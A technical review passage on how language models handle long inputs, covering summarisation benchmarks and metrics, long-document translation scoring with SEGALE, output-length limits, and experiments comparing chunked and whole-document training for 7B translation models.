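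The metric also rewards length and wording. With the instruction last, Yi-1.5 34B Chat scored higher than its base model at 16k, 32k and 64k, although the base model wrote cleaner summaries and the chat model repeated itself more. GPT-4o scored only 15.5 at 16k, below the much smaller GLM-4 9B Chat at 19.0. GPT-4o's summaries were short and often commented on the story's themes, while the references contain only events. Some of its low score therefore reflects style, although Wei and colleagues think the vague comments may also mean that it retained fewer events.

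Factual mistakes may barely lower a summary's ROUGE-L score. A 300-word summary that matches the reference exactly, except that it names the wrong murderer, still scores 99.7. *LongNovel* (2026) addresses this problem by testing whether models can detect false statements in summaries of novels, at lengths from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The test covers eight kinds of error, including wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed causes.

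Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMLDSum-LLM*, scored summaries of long documents containing images by ROUGE-L and by how many of the reference's factual claims they included. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 0.30 on ROUGE-L, but GPT-5's summaries included 90% of the claims and Claude's included 67%. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, try to reduce the metric's dependence on wording by giving half the weight to similarity of meaning and comparing each summary with three references, keeping the best match.

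### Newer open-weight models

Zhang and colleagues also broke down their scores by length, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Gemma 3 27B's ROUGE-L score fell from 0.25 to 0.14 and Gemma 3 12B's from 0.29 to 0.16, while Qwen3-VL 32B's stayed nearly level. A Qwen3-VL 8B model they trained for this task averaged 0.37 over all lengths, but its training rewarded ROUGE directly, so part of that score comes from learning the metric. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, and the documents differ at each length.

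*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses a stricter score for summaries of the records of American civil rights lawsuits. A language model extracts up to 26 kinds of information from each summary, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of a settlement, and compares them with those in a legal expert's summary. The total score, from 0 to 100, also takes account of other facts and writing style. There are 20 cases at each length.

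| Model | Window | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 20B | 128k | 56.2 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 131k | 54.4 | 52.3 | 51.3 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 131k | 55.0 | 50.3 | 48.3 | 43.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 262k | 55.6 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 128k | 51.2 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128k | 52.7 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 38.3 | 32.3 |
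| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1M | 61.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 51.0 | 51.9 |

The open-weight models kept between 84% and 94% of their scores as inputs grew from 32k to 128k tokens, and none collapsed as Qwen1.5 had. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Gemma 3 12B did better than the 27B version at every length from 64k upwards, and in CNNSum a 7B version of InternLM2.5 came within 6% of the 20B chat model.

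When a case exceeded a model's window, Dou and colleagues cut text from the end of each document, so most of the drop at 256k could come from missing evidence. Qwen3 30B-A3B is the exception because its window holds most cases of that length. It still lost 7.3 points between 128k and 256k, about as many as GPT-oss 20B, which could read only about half of each record. Fitting the rest of the text in its window seems not to have helped Qwen3 much.

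The models' mistakes were mostly omissions. Dou and colleagues tested 12 models, and for 10 of them the share of extracted information that was correct was at least 10 points higher than the share of the expert's information that the model covered. For cases of 256k and 512k tokens, the experts wrote about 1,200 words on average, but most of the proprietary models wrote only 500 to 800.

Comparisons with human writers also show omissions on long documents. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) grouped scientific papers into three length ranges and found that the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points in the shortest group to 0.54 in the longest. In *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026), a baseline model's summaries became less relevant as transcripts grew, and for transcripts over 10,000 tokens they shrank to under 1% of the source. The human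 references in that test average only 0.62% of the source, so brevity alone is not the fault.

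## Translating one novel in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens

Translating a novel requires a much longer output than summarising it. Wang and colleagues had seven instruction-tuned open-weight models translate a Chinese novel into English in pieces of 1,000 tokens (1k), 2k, 4k and 8k. They used the same novel at every length, so harder passages can't explain lower scores on the longer pieces.

Longer pieces are useful because a model that sees more of the text can keep names and terms consistent. *Index-Translate* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives an example from a book on glacial history. When the report's 9-billion-parameter model translated the whole document at once, it used different Chinese words for an ice age and for the glacials, the cold phases within it. Qwen3.8 Flash, translating chunk by chunk, confused the two even with a glossary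 based on the full text.

### Seven models and one book

The seven models were EuroLLM 9B, Aya Expanse 8B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 14B and 72B. Most of them translated pieces of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens much worse than shorter ones. EuroLLM wrote summaries of the 4,000-token pieces instead of translating them.

Qwen2.5 72B was the one clear exception. Its quality stayed fairly stable across all four lengths and rose slightly up to 4k, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its use of the extra context. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1 70B is almost as large and they don't count it as an exception. They published the scores as a graph without a table of values, so the declines are hard to compare precisely with those on other benchmarks.

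The evidence comes from one book and one language direction, and includes no base models. The book also comes from a public training set, because the matching test set contains only separate chapters, so some of the models may have already seen the novel and its English translation. That would raise their scores, though probably at every length.

### Matching each sentence with its source

Wang and colleagues call their scoring method SEGALE, for "segment, align, evaluate". It works as follows:

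1. A program splits the translation into sentences.
2. An embedding model turns each sentence, and each short run of neighbouring sentences, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An alignment program uses these numbers to pair source and translation in order. It can pair one sentence with several, or leave a sentence without a partner.
3. COMET, or a similar trained metric called MetricX, scores each pair.
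4. Every sentence without a partner gets the worst possible score, which is 0 on COMET and 25 on MetricX, where lower is better. The average of all these scores is the document's score.

Suppose a source has 100 sentences and the translation leaves out 20 of them. If the other 80 score 0.80 on COMET, the document scores

$$\frac{80 \times 0.80 + 20 \times 0}{100} = 0.64$$

Invented sentences also lower the score. If the same translation added 25 sentences with no basis in the source, the average would cover 125 items and fall to 0.51.

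The score therefore depends heavily on coverage. On a standard test of single sentences, Li and colleagues report COMET scores of 0.875 for Hy-MT2 7B, a translation model, and 0.832 for Qwen3.5 9B. If a translation scored 0.875 on every sentence, leaving out one sentence in twenty would lower its score by about as much as the gap between these two models. To help separate coverage from quality, Wang and colleagues also report the share of unmatched sentences. That share rose with length, which showed that omissions and additions caused much of the decline on the novel.

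The hardest part is deciding when to leave a sentence unmatched. The alignment program applies a penalty for each unmatched sentence. If the penalty is too high, the program pairs unrelated sentences, but if it is too low, even good translations go unmatched. Wang and colleagues start with a high penalty and lower it in small steps. When the share of unmatched sentences jumps, or the remaining pairs match suspiciously well, they go back one step.

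The test used translations from a 2024 contest, with 10% of the sentences deleted from either the source or the translation. The last three columns show the rank correlation between COMET scores and human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. "Known pairs" uses the correct sentence pairs, and mwerSegmenter is an older tool for pairing sentences.

| Test set | Truly unmatched | SEGALE found | mwerSegmenter found | Agreement, known pairs | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter |
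|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Additions | 10% | 11.2% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Omissions | 10% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

SEGALE found only a little over half of the omissions, so it may understate how much text the models left out of the novel. The agreement figures for the altered sets also result partly from how Wang and colleagues scored the artificial gaps. No human had rated these gaps, so the team gave each one the worst human rating, much as SEGALE gives it the worst score.

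### Why a missing sentence can go unnoticed

Trained metrics can overlook missing sentences even in texts short enough for them to score. Wang and colleagues joined the sentences of short documents, deleted one or two sentences from the translation, and scored the whole text at once with MetricX. The deletions changed the scores only slightly.

The older tool fails for a different reason. It splits the translation into segments that share as many words as possible with the reference sentences, and the tested version had to assign some text to every reference sentence. When the translation omits a sentence, the tool fills the gap with parts of the neighbouring sentences, which then look badly translated.

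*Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) goes further and claims that BLEU-type metrics don't capture omissions or invented content at all, which is too strong because BLEU penalises short output. But different word choices can easily lower the score as much as a few missing sentences, so the score alone doesn't show that anything is missing.

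### Judges that list fewer errors

A language model could judge a translation by comparing it with the source and listing the errors. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the same translations presented as segments (averaging 103 tokens, including the source), whole documents (507 tokens) and groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The models flagged far fewer errors in the longer texts. Haiku and GPT-4o also became worse at matching human experts' ranking of the translation systems.

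The groups of five documents were only a little longer than a 1,000-token piece of the novel and its translation together.

The judges' tendency to write short answers may be part of the problem. Sonnet's error lists for whole documents translated into German averaged about 300 tokens, but the lists added up to about 1,000 tokens when Domhan and Zhu had it check the same documents segment by segment. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, 99% of answers are shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list would be an unusually long answer.

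One remedy was to show the judge the full document but ask about one sentence of the translation at a time. This kept the number of errors it found much steadier as texts grew. However, this method can't penalise the omission of a whole sentence, because the judge only checks sentences that appear in the translation. Domhan and Zhu therefore prefer to fine-tune the judge on texts of different lengths where possible, which also worked well with GPT-4o.

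### Limits on output length

Most of the seven models can generate at most 8k tokens at a time, and EuroLLM only 4k, so the translation of an 8k piece might not fit. In the longest book passages that Li and colleagues used, 64,000 tokens of Chinese corresponded to roughly 68,000 to 82,000 tokens of English. At that ratio, an 8k piece would need 8,500 to 10,000 tokens in English, and the model would have to stop before the end.

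The ratio depends on how a model splits text, and Wang and colleagues measured the pieces with a separate tokenizer, so the true figure could be lower. Qwen2.5 72B also stayed fairly stable at 8k, although it has the same limit as most of the other models. The limit probably didn't cut much off its translations, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the others failed. At 4k, the limit could explain only EuroLLM's failure.

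Most models stop well before they reach such a limit. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked four open-weight and four proprietary models for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None wrote much more than 2,000 words, even though the open-weight ones were allowed 32,000 tokens.

To find out why, they instruction-tuned the base model GLM-4 9B three times, using the same 180,000 chat examples but removing answers above a certain length:

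| Longest answer in the tuning data | Share of examples kept | Longest answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The maximum length of the model's answers closely tracked the maximum length of answers in its tuning data. Only 0.1% of the original examples had answers of more than 2,000 words, so ordinary tuning includes very little training on longer answers.

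This could explain why so many models struggled with the novel at 4k. The English translation of a 4k piece has about 3,000 words, compared with about 1,500 for a 2k piece. But Bai and colleagues tested writing, where the model has to decide when an article is finished, whereas in translation it can see from the source how much is left.

### Later tests of the 2,000-word limit

Bai and colleagues raised the limit by adding 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the tuning data. GPT-4o planned each answer and then wrote it paragraph by paragraph. Models tuned on these answers could write 10,000 to 20,000 words.

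Long answers alone were not enough, though. In another version, the 6,000 answers were long texts from pretraining data, and a model had written instructions to match them. On requests for more than 4,000 words, the resulting model scored zero for length, meaning it wrote less than a third of what was asked. Bai and colleagues blame the messy texts and the instructions, which differed from real requests.

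In *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) found that the 2,000-word limit depends on the task. They asked models to write texts with many required parts, such as a diary entry for every week of the year or a plan for each floor of a 100-storey building. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 8,804 words on average and completed 93.5% of the parts in the shorter version of the test. The same model had scored zero for length when Bai and colleagues asked for more than 4,000 words.

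A source text gives a translator a similar list of parts to work through, so the scarcity of long answers may limit translation less than it limits free writing. Wu and colleagues also began each answer with an opening designed to prevent refusals, which may have helped.

Bai and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 8B, tuned for long output, wrote more on this test (11,036 words) but completed only 46% of the parts. Training on long essays evidently did not teach it to work through a list. *LongWriter-Zero*, a later method, replaces training on synthetic answers with reinforcement learning, partly because those answers are often incoherent and monotonous.

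Models can also lose text when they only have to copy it. *When Do Agents Help?* tested models on matching classical texts with their translations. A single request recovered 71.5% of the units in whole documents, and only 49% for one text. A multi-step system recovered 84.3%, and adding an error check raised this to 92.1%. Some of the losses may be wrong matches rather than missing text.

### A summary in place of a translation

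EuroLLM's summaries were in English, so the model followed the instruction about language but not the request to translate. Thousands of tokens of story may have weakened the instruction's influence. Another possibility is that long texts in tuning data come with requests for summaries more often than for translations, so a long input itself makes a summary more likely. The 4k output limit may also have contributed.

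Wang and colleagues did not test these explanations. Repeating the instruction after the piece would be a simple check, since the position of the instruction made a large difference to some models' summaries of Chinese novels.

GPT-4o did something similar in the tests by Wu and colleagues. It completed only 67.2% of the parts, compared with 97% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. This was because GPT-4o sometimes treated the task as too long and wrote a few sample entries instead. A model can therefore shorten a task even when it can write more.

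### Thousands of examples and one sentence to translate

A long input does much less harm when the output is short. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) filled the prompt with up to a million tokens of sample text, then asked for a translation of one sentence. They tested translation between English and two lower-resource Indonesian languages, Javanese and Sundanese. The samples were ordinary web text, instructions with answers, or sentences paired with translations.

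The models were Qwen2.5 7B and Nemotron 8B, a relative of Llama 3.1, both in versions built for a million tokens. More samples at first improved the translations by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 on COMET, and most of that gain had come by about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens.

Salim and colleagues say that quality typically peaked in that range, but in their tables Qwen peaked later. Its best COMET score came at 131,000 or 262,000 tokens in all 16 combinations of sample type and language direction. With English-Javanese pairs, for example, its score for translating into English rose from 0.696 without samples to 0.752 at 262,000 tokens. Nemotron always did best with 32,000 tokens or fewer.

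Both models got worse as the input approached the full context window. Qwen's quality dropped abruptly in some settings, occasionally below its level with no samples. Its answers also became much longer, though it still had only one sentence to translate. Cutting off the extra text barely improved the scores, so the translations themselves must have been poor.

A 7B model could translate a sentence at the end of a prompt of up to 262,000 tokens, while most of the models given the novel had trouble with pieces of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from covering the whole text and writing out its translation than from the length of the input. The comparison is loose, because Salim and colleagues used models specially trained on long inputs and put the request right next to the sentence.

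### Whole documents in 2026

Newer models still differ far more in translating long documents than in summarising them. *MGAL* includes both tasks, using United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. The documents average 28,000 tokens for summarisation and 33,000 for translation. The last two models in the table are proprietary.

| Model | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Translations, BLEU |
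|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 26.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 22.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15.5 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9 | 36.2 |

The two Qwen3 models scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries but less than a third as high on translations. The larger Qwen3 model was slightly worse at translation than the smaller one. Some of the low BLEU scores may be due to models stopping early, since a full translation of 33,000 tokens exceeds many models' output limits.

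Li and colleagues used SEGALE with COMET to score whole documents, each translated in a single output. These are their results for Chinese web novels translated into English, with lengths in Chinese tokens:

| Model | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2 7B | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hy-MT2 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| North Small Translate | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
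| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Index-NativeLong 2B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Index-NativeLong 9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Hy-MT2 7B's score fell sharply between 4k and 8k tokens, as it did on a second collection of Chinese novels and on English books translated into Chinese. Li and colleagues report that the Hy-MT2 models sometimes stopped after a short fragment. If the sentences the 7B model translated were as good at 8k as at 4k, its score of 0.29 at 8k means it translated about 39% of the text.

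Other models failed later and in different ways. North Small Translate, which officially supports only 16k tokens, sometimes repeated itself endlessly on long inputs. Qwen3.8 Flash left some sentences unfinished or untranslated.

Index-NativeLong 9B scored almost as well at 64k tokens as at 4k. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned it on book passages of 4k to 64k tokens, the same range as the test, paired with their complete translations. They also designed the test and used it while developing the model, so the comparison favours their model. Even so, the result shows that a model of this size can translate a 64,000-token text in one output when its training includes translations of that length.

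## Training 7B translators on chunks and on whole documents

Index-NativeLong 9B could translate 64,000 tokens in one output after training on complete translations of that length. Cutting every document into chunks of a length the model was already trained on takes fewer resources. In *Doc2FRC* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues trained 7B models on whole documents and on chunks to test whether models fail well inside their context windows because the documents differ in length from their training examples.

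### Two models with the same window

Both models in the study accept about 32,000 tokens. TowerInstruct 7B ("Tower" below) is a version of Mistral 7B that its developers tuned for translating sentences, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is a general-purpose model. The main test uses TED talks in six languages paired with English. The talks average about 1,650 English words, so a talk and its translation together take up roughly 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, at most a quarter of that limit.

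Tower scored 6.5 d-BLEU when it translated whole talks from English and 32.2 when it received the same talks in chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. Qwen scored 25.9 on whole talks and 30.0 on chunks. For translation into English, chunking raised Tower's score from 10.4 to 33.6 but made almost no difference to Qwen's (35.5 and 35.4).

Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation*, also ran Tower on whole TED talks, and much of the translation was missing. Into English, BLEU's penalty for short output cut Tower's score by 79%, which corresponds to translations about 40% as long as the references. The translations had other faults too, because they would have scored only about 11 without the penalty. On Chinese web novels, Tower's translations were long enough but still scored 7.3.

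Tower and Qwen have different base models as well as different tuning, and Tower uses sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends to only a limited number of recent tokens. Neither the base model nor the attention method can be the main reason for Tower's failure, because Tower scored 34.4 on whole talks translated from English after Wang and colleagues trained it on whole documents.

### Learning to stop after one sentence

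Small translation models had the same weakness before large language models replaced them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Document-level Neural Machine Translation*, trained one model on single sentences and another on whole documents. The sentence-trained model got much worse on long passages, and the document-trained model got much worse on short ones. A third model, trained on full documents together with their halves, quarters and smaller pieces, handled both.

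On English-German TED talks, where the training set had only 1,700 talks, adding chunks to the whole talks raised d-BLEU from 4.7 to 29.3. With 118,000 documents from the European Parliament, training on whole documents alone gave 34.2, almost as much as the mixture's 34.5. The low score from whole TED talks alone was therefore probably due to having too few examples rather than to length itself.

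Li, Li and colleagues reported a more extreme case in Llama 2 in *Enhancing Document-level Translation of Large Language Model via Translation Mixed-instructions* (January 2024). They tuned its base models on translated news commentary, either as single sentences or as a mixture of sentences and longer pieces of up to 2,048 tokens. The scores below are for German to English. The first column uses ordinary BLEU and the others use d-BLEU, so only scores in the same column are directly comparable.

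| Model | Tuned on | One sentence | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sentences | 40.9 | 23.1 | – | – |
| | Mixed lengths | 41.2 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Sentences | 42.7 | 0.1 | – | – |
| | Mixed lengths | 42.5 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 43.6 |

The sentence-tuned models translated the first sentence or the first few well and left the rest untranslated. They had probably learned to stop early because every example in their tuning data ended after one sentence. Lack of room can't explain the failure, since a 512-token piece and its translation fill only about a quarter of Llama 2's context window.

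When Li and colleagues took their training sentence pairs from 3,000 articles instead of 1,000, translations of 512-token pieces from German, French, Spanish and Russian got much worse still. Translations from Chinese improved, which they attribute to how little Chinese was in Llama 2's earlier training data.

Models tuned on mixed lengths covered every source sentence in 94% to 98% of their translated documents, and most of the other translations missed only one or two sentences at the end. Tuning on 512-token pieces alone also improved translations of 2,048-token inputs, so the training data doesn't need to include every length, but the results were best at 512 tokens.

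### Cutting a document into chunks of similar length

The simplest way to cut a document is to fill each chunk up to a token limit before starting the next. With a limit of 512 tokens, a document of 1,100 tokens becomes two chunks of 512 and a remainder of 76. A model trained on such chunks is therefore trained mostly on inputs of one length, with some short remainders.

Wang and colleagues instead keep every chunk between 256 and 512 tokens, both in training and in use. Their program works as follows:

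1. It sets aside any sentence longer than 512 tokens as a chunk of its own.
2. For each sentence $i$ in turn, it finds the lowest cost of dividing the text up to that point:

$$f(i) = \min_{j<i}\big[f(j) + (\ell_{j,i} - 384)^2\big]$$

3. At the last sentence, it traces its choices back to the beginning and cuts the text there.
4. If no division keeps every chunk within the range, it searches again and permits up to eight exceptions. The cost of each exception is the square of the number of tokens by which it misses the range.

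Here $\ell_{j,i}$ is the number of tokens in sentences $j+1$ through $i$, and the program considers only chunks of 256 to 512 tokens, a range whose midpoint is 384. This technique, called dynamic programming, saves time because the program reuses the best division of each shorter stretch instead of trying every combination.

If the sentence boundaries allow it, the 1,100-token document divides into three chunks of about 367 tokens, with a penalty of about 900. Four chunks of 275 tokens would also fit the range, but the penalty would be more than 47,000.

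Training also requires the translation of each chunk. To find it, the program compares the sentences at the start and end of the chunk with sentences at a similar point in the translated document, and picks the closest in meaning. Wang and colleagues then discard pairs whose length ratio is too far from the usual one for that language.

### The training formats and their results

The training data came from DocBlocks, a collection of translated TED talks, news, parliamentary debates and Chinese web novels that Ramos and colleagues had assembled. Wang and colleagues arranged it in several ways:

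- Whole documents: the model learns to translate each document in one output.
- Separate chunk models: three models learn to translate one chunk at a time. The first sees only that chunk, the second also sees the chunk before it, and the third sees the two chunks before it.
- One chunk model: a single model translates the first chunk alone, the second with one earlier chunk, and the rest with two.
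- Four parts: the program merges the chunks into four larger parts, and the model sees all the earlier parts when it translates the next.
- Mixed: a single model learns every chunk three times, with no earlier chunk, one, and two.

The earlier chunks are in the source language only, so the model can translate all the chunks of a document at the same time.

The table gives d-BLEU scores for translating TED talks from English, Chinese web novels into English, and news articles from English. The news set, GlobVDoc, contains ten Global Voices articles of about 1,100 words each for each of nine languages. Wang and colleagues built it to be independent of the usual training collections. The separate chunk models used two earlier chunks as context.

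| Model | Training | TED from English | Web novels | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | None, tested on chunks | 32.2 | 17.4 | 37.6 |
| | Whole documents | 34.4 | 25.1 | 37.7 |
| | Four parts | 35.8 | 27.6 | 42.0 |
| | One chunk model | 38.3 | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| | Separate chunk models | 38.8 | 26.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | None, tested on chunks | 30.0 | 19.4 | 34.8 |
| | Whole documents | 29.2 | 26.3 | 40.4 |
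| | Four parts | 30.7 | 26.4 | 37.7 |
| | One chunk model | 37.0 | 26.7 | 41.1 |
| | Separate chunk models | 38.3 | 26.4 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Whole documents, no tuning | 36.5 | 22.9 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole documents, no tuning | 40.1 | 21.5 | 46.5 |

Tower did better with chunk training than with whole-document training on all three test sets. Chunk training raised Qwen's scores by eight or nine points on the TED talks, but on the novels and the news its chunk-trained versions were within about a point of the whole-document version. On the news, the separate chunk models did slightly worse, mainly because of low scores in Korean and Chinese.

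The mixed version of Tower scored 36.5 on the TED talks and 25.6 on the novels, lower than the separate models. It had apparently learned to ignore the context, since it lost at most one point on the novels when Wang and colleagues replaced the earlier chunks with text from an unrelated document in another language. The other chunk models lost three to five points.

Training three separate models took 114 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The single chunk model did about as well on most tests, so it seems the more practical choice.

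### TED scores that look too good

The same models' scores for translating TED talks into English need to be read with more caution. In the last column, GPT-4.1 rated each translation out of 100 by comparing it with the source and the reference.

| System | d-BLEU | d-COMET | GPT-4.1 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, separate chunk models | 67.2 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Tower, the same with LoRA | 43.9 | 86.3 | – |
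| Qwen2.5, separate chunk models | 46.8 | 85.5 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7 | 86.2 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 91.9 |

A 7B model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 17 points on d-BLEU, which measures how much wording a translation shares with a reference translation. But the two were level on d-COMET, and GPT-4.1 rated Gemini's translations almost nine points higher. *Same evaluation, more tokens* describes how judges tend to overlook errors in long texts, but this affects every system in the table, so it probably doesn't explain such a large gap in GPT-4.1's ratings.

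The most likely explanation is that Tower had already been trained on the English text of some test talks. DocBlocks includes TED talks from the 2016 and 2017 editions of IWSLT, the yearly translation campaign that also supplied the test, and Wang and colleagues don't report checking for talks that appear in both. After training, they found that DocBlocks contained test chapters from GuoFeng, a collection of Chinese web novels, and dropped that test. Ramos and colleagues had used GuoFeng to test their own models trained on DocBlocks, and reported 37.6 for Tower against 17.5 for GPT-4o.

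Overlap would also explain why the scores are extraordinarily high only for translation into English. Most TED talks are given in English, and each is translated into many languages. If a talk is in both the German test set and the Korean training set, the model has already been trained to produce the English text that the test uses as its reference.

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full training does, so the model has less capacity to memorise. Tower's d-BLEU into English was 23 points lower with LoRA, but its d-COMET hardly changed. On the independent news articles, LoRA scored slightly higher than full training, at about 43 against 42.

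There is also direct evidence that these models can memorise their training data. The mixed version of Tower scored about 97 on a sample of its own training chunks, close to a word-for-word copy of the reference translations. Replacing the earlier chunks with unrelated text lowered the scores of Tower's other chunk models by 7 to 11 points when translating into English, but by less than 2 when translating from English. Wang and colleagues interpret the benefit of earlier chunks when translating into English as a sign that the task depends on context, but an earlier chunk could also help a model recognise a talk it has seen before.

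Proving the overlap would require comparing the talks in the two sets. Without that comparison, the scores for translation from English and the news scores are better evidence about chunking.

### How closely the lengths have to match

If a mismatch between training and input length does harm, a model trained on whole documents should have trouble with chunks. Tower did have trouble on the web novels, scoring 25.1 on whole texts but 22.0 on chunks after whole-document training. But on TED talks translated from English, chunks made almost no difference to Tower and raised Qwen's score from 29.2 to 32.1. Chunks can therefore help by preventing breakdowns, even when they don't match the training length.

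The chunk-trained models did best when the test chunks had the same range of lengths as the training chunks, and Tower was more sensitive to this than Qwen. Wang and colleagues also joined chapters of the web novels into increasingly long texts, up to whole books. The length of the full text made little difference to the chunk-trained models, because they always translated pieces with lengths like those in training. The models trained on whole documents or on four parts got worse beyond a certain length.

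The match doesn't have to be exact. Tower models trained on the simpler chunks, with their short leftovers, came within 0.4 points of the fixed-range models on TED talks translated from English, on novels and on news, when both had two earlier chunks as context. Training and testing on chunks of up to 256 tokens, or of 512 to 768, also gave scores within a point of those for the original range on these three tests.

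A difference in length between training and test documents can't fully explain the failures on whole documents. The TED talks in DocBlocks average about 2,500 words, so whole-document training included plenty of examples at least as long as the test talks. Tower still repeated itself in 13.6% of its TED translations after that training.

The whole-document models also trained on fewer examples, about 242,000 compared with more than a million for each chunk model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

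### New positions, same lengths

Wang and colleagues also kept the whole documents and changed only the position numbers. For Qwen, they used position interpolation with a factor of 4 in both training and use. For Tower, they added offsets during training, so a document might start at position 10,000 instead of zero. In one version they chose the offsets at random, and in another they chose them so that every position in the window came up equally often.

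The TED scores in this table are averages over both directions, so the suspicious results into English raise the chunk models' scores. Repetition is the share of TED translations with repeated phrases.

| Model | Training | TED | Repetition | Web novels | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Whole documents | 25.8 | 5.75% | 26.3 | 40.4 |
| | Whole documents, interpolation | 36.4 | 1.34% | 26.1 | 39.8 |
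| | Chunks, one earlier chunk | 42.8 | 1.07% | 26.6 | 39.2 |
| Tower | Whole documents | 25.8 | 13.64% | 25.1 | 37.7 |
| | Whole documents, random offsets | 31.0 | 8.83% | 26.5 | 41.1 |
| | Whole documents, even offsets | 35.0 | 7.36% | 26.3 | 41.5 |
| | Chunks, one earlier chunk | 53.2 | 1.07% | 27.2 | 41.9 |

With interpolation, Qwen repeated itself in about a quarter as many TED translations, although the documents were the same length. The way a model handles position can therefore cause repetition independently of text length. Positions unseen in training probably don't explain this, because the talks fit easily in the window. Interpolation makes a distance of 4,000 tokens look like 1,000, which is much more common in training, so the result is compatible with An and colleagues' explanation that models are trained too little on long distances.

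Interpolation slightly lowered Qwen's scores on the novels and the news. The whole-document version had not repeated itself on either set, so there was no repetition to remove. Interpolation seems to prevent breakdowns without improving ordinary translations.

A few failed translations can lower d-BLEU a great deal. The metric pools the words of all the talks, so one output that repeats a phrase for thousands of tokens counts as much as many normal ones. After whole-document training, Tower scored 17.2 d-BLEU when translating into English. It scored 37.9 when Wang and colleagues computed BLEU for each talk and averaged the results, so most of its translations were evidently usable.

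Tower's improvement with offsets is harder to explain. Tower uses RoPE, so adding the same number to every position leaves the distances between tokens unchanged and should have no effect apart from rounding errors. Peng and colleagues saw no significant benefit in TowerBase, an earlier model from the same family.

Chance may account for part of the gain. On the news articles, the whole-document version of Tower scored 15.1 into Dutch, compared with 39.0 for the separate chunk models. This result, from ten articles, lowers its average over nine languages by about 2.7 points. A second training run that happened to avoid a few breakdowns would raise the average by a similar amount, with or without offsets.

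### Consistent names and spreading errors

Chunking makes translations less consistent when a name or a term comes up throughout a document. To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues took every name that appears at least twice in the reference and calculated how often the model used its own most common translation of it. If a model translates a name the same way in four out of five places, it scores 80% for that name.

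The models trained on whole documents or on four parts were more consistent than the chunk models, and the four-part models matched or beat the large commercial models. The chunk models were less consistent because, even with two earlier chunks as context, they are given only the source text and not their earlier translations of names.

Also giving Tower its previous translation raised consistency on the web novels from 79.8% to 83.7%, although d-BLEU fell slightly, from 27.2 to 26.9. Translation took about 2.5 times as long on average, because the model had to translate the chunks one after another.

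Including earlier translations in the prompt also lets a failure in one chunk affect the next, which can't happen without them. On TED talks from English, Wang and colleagues found 19 chunks in which this version of Tower began repeating itself before the end of the talk. In 17 of these cases, the following chunks broke down too. One Chinese translation stayed broken through its last seven chunks.

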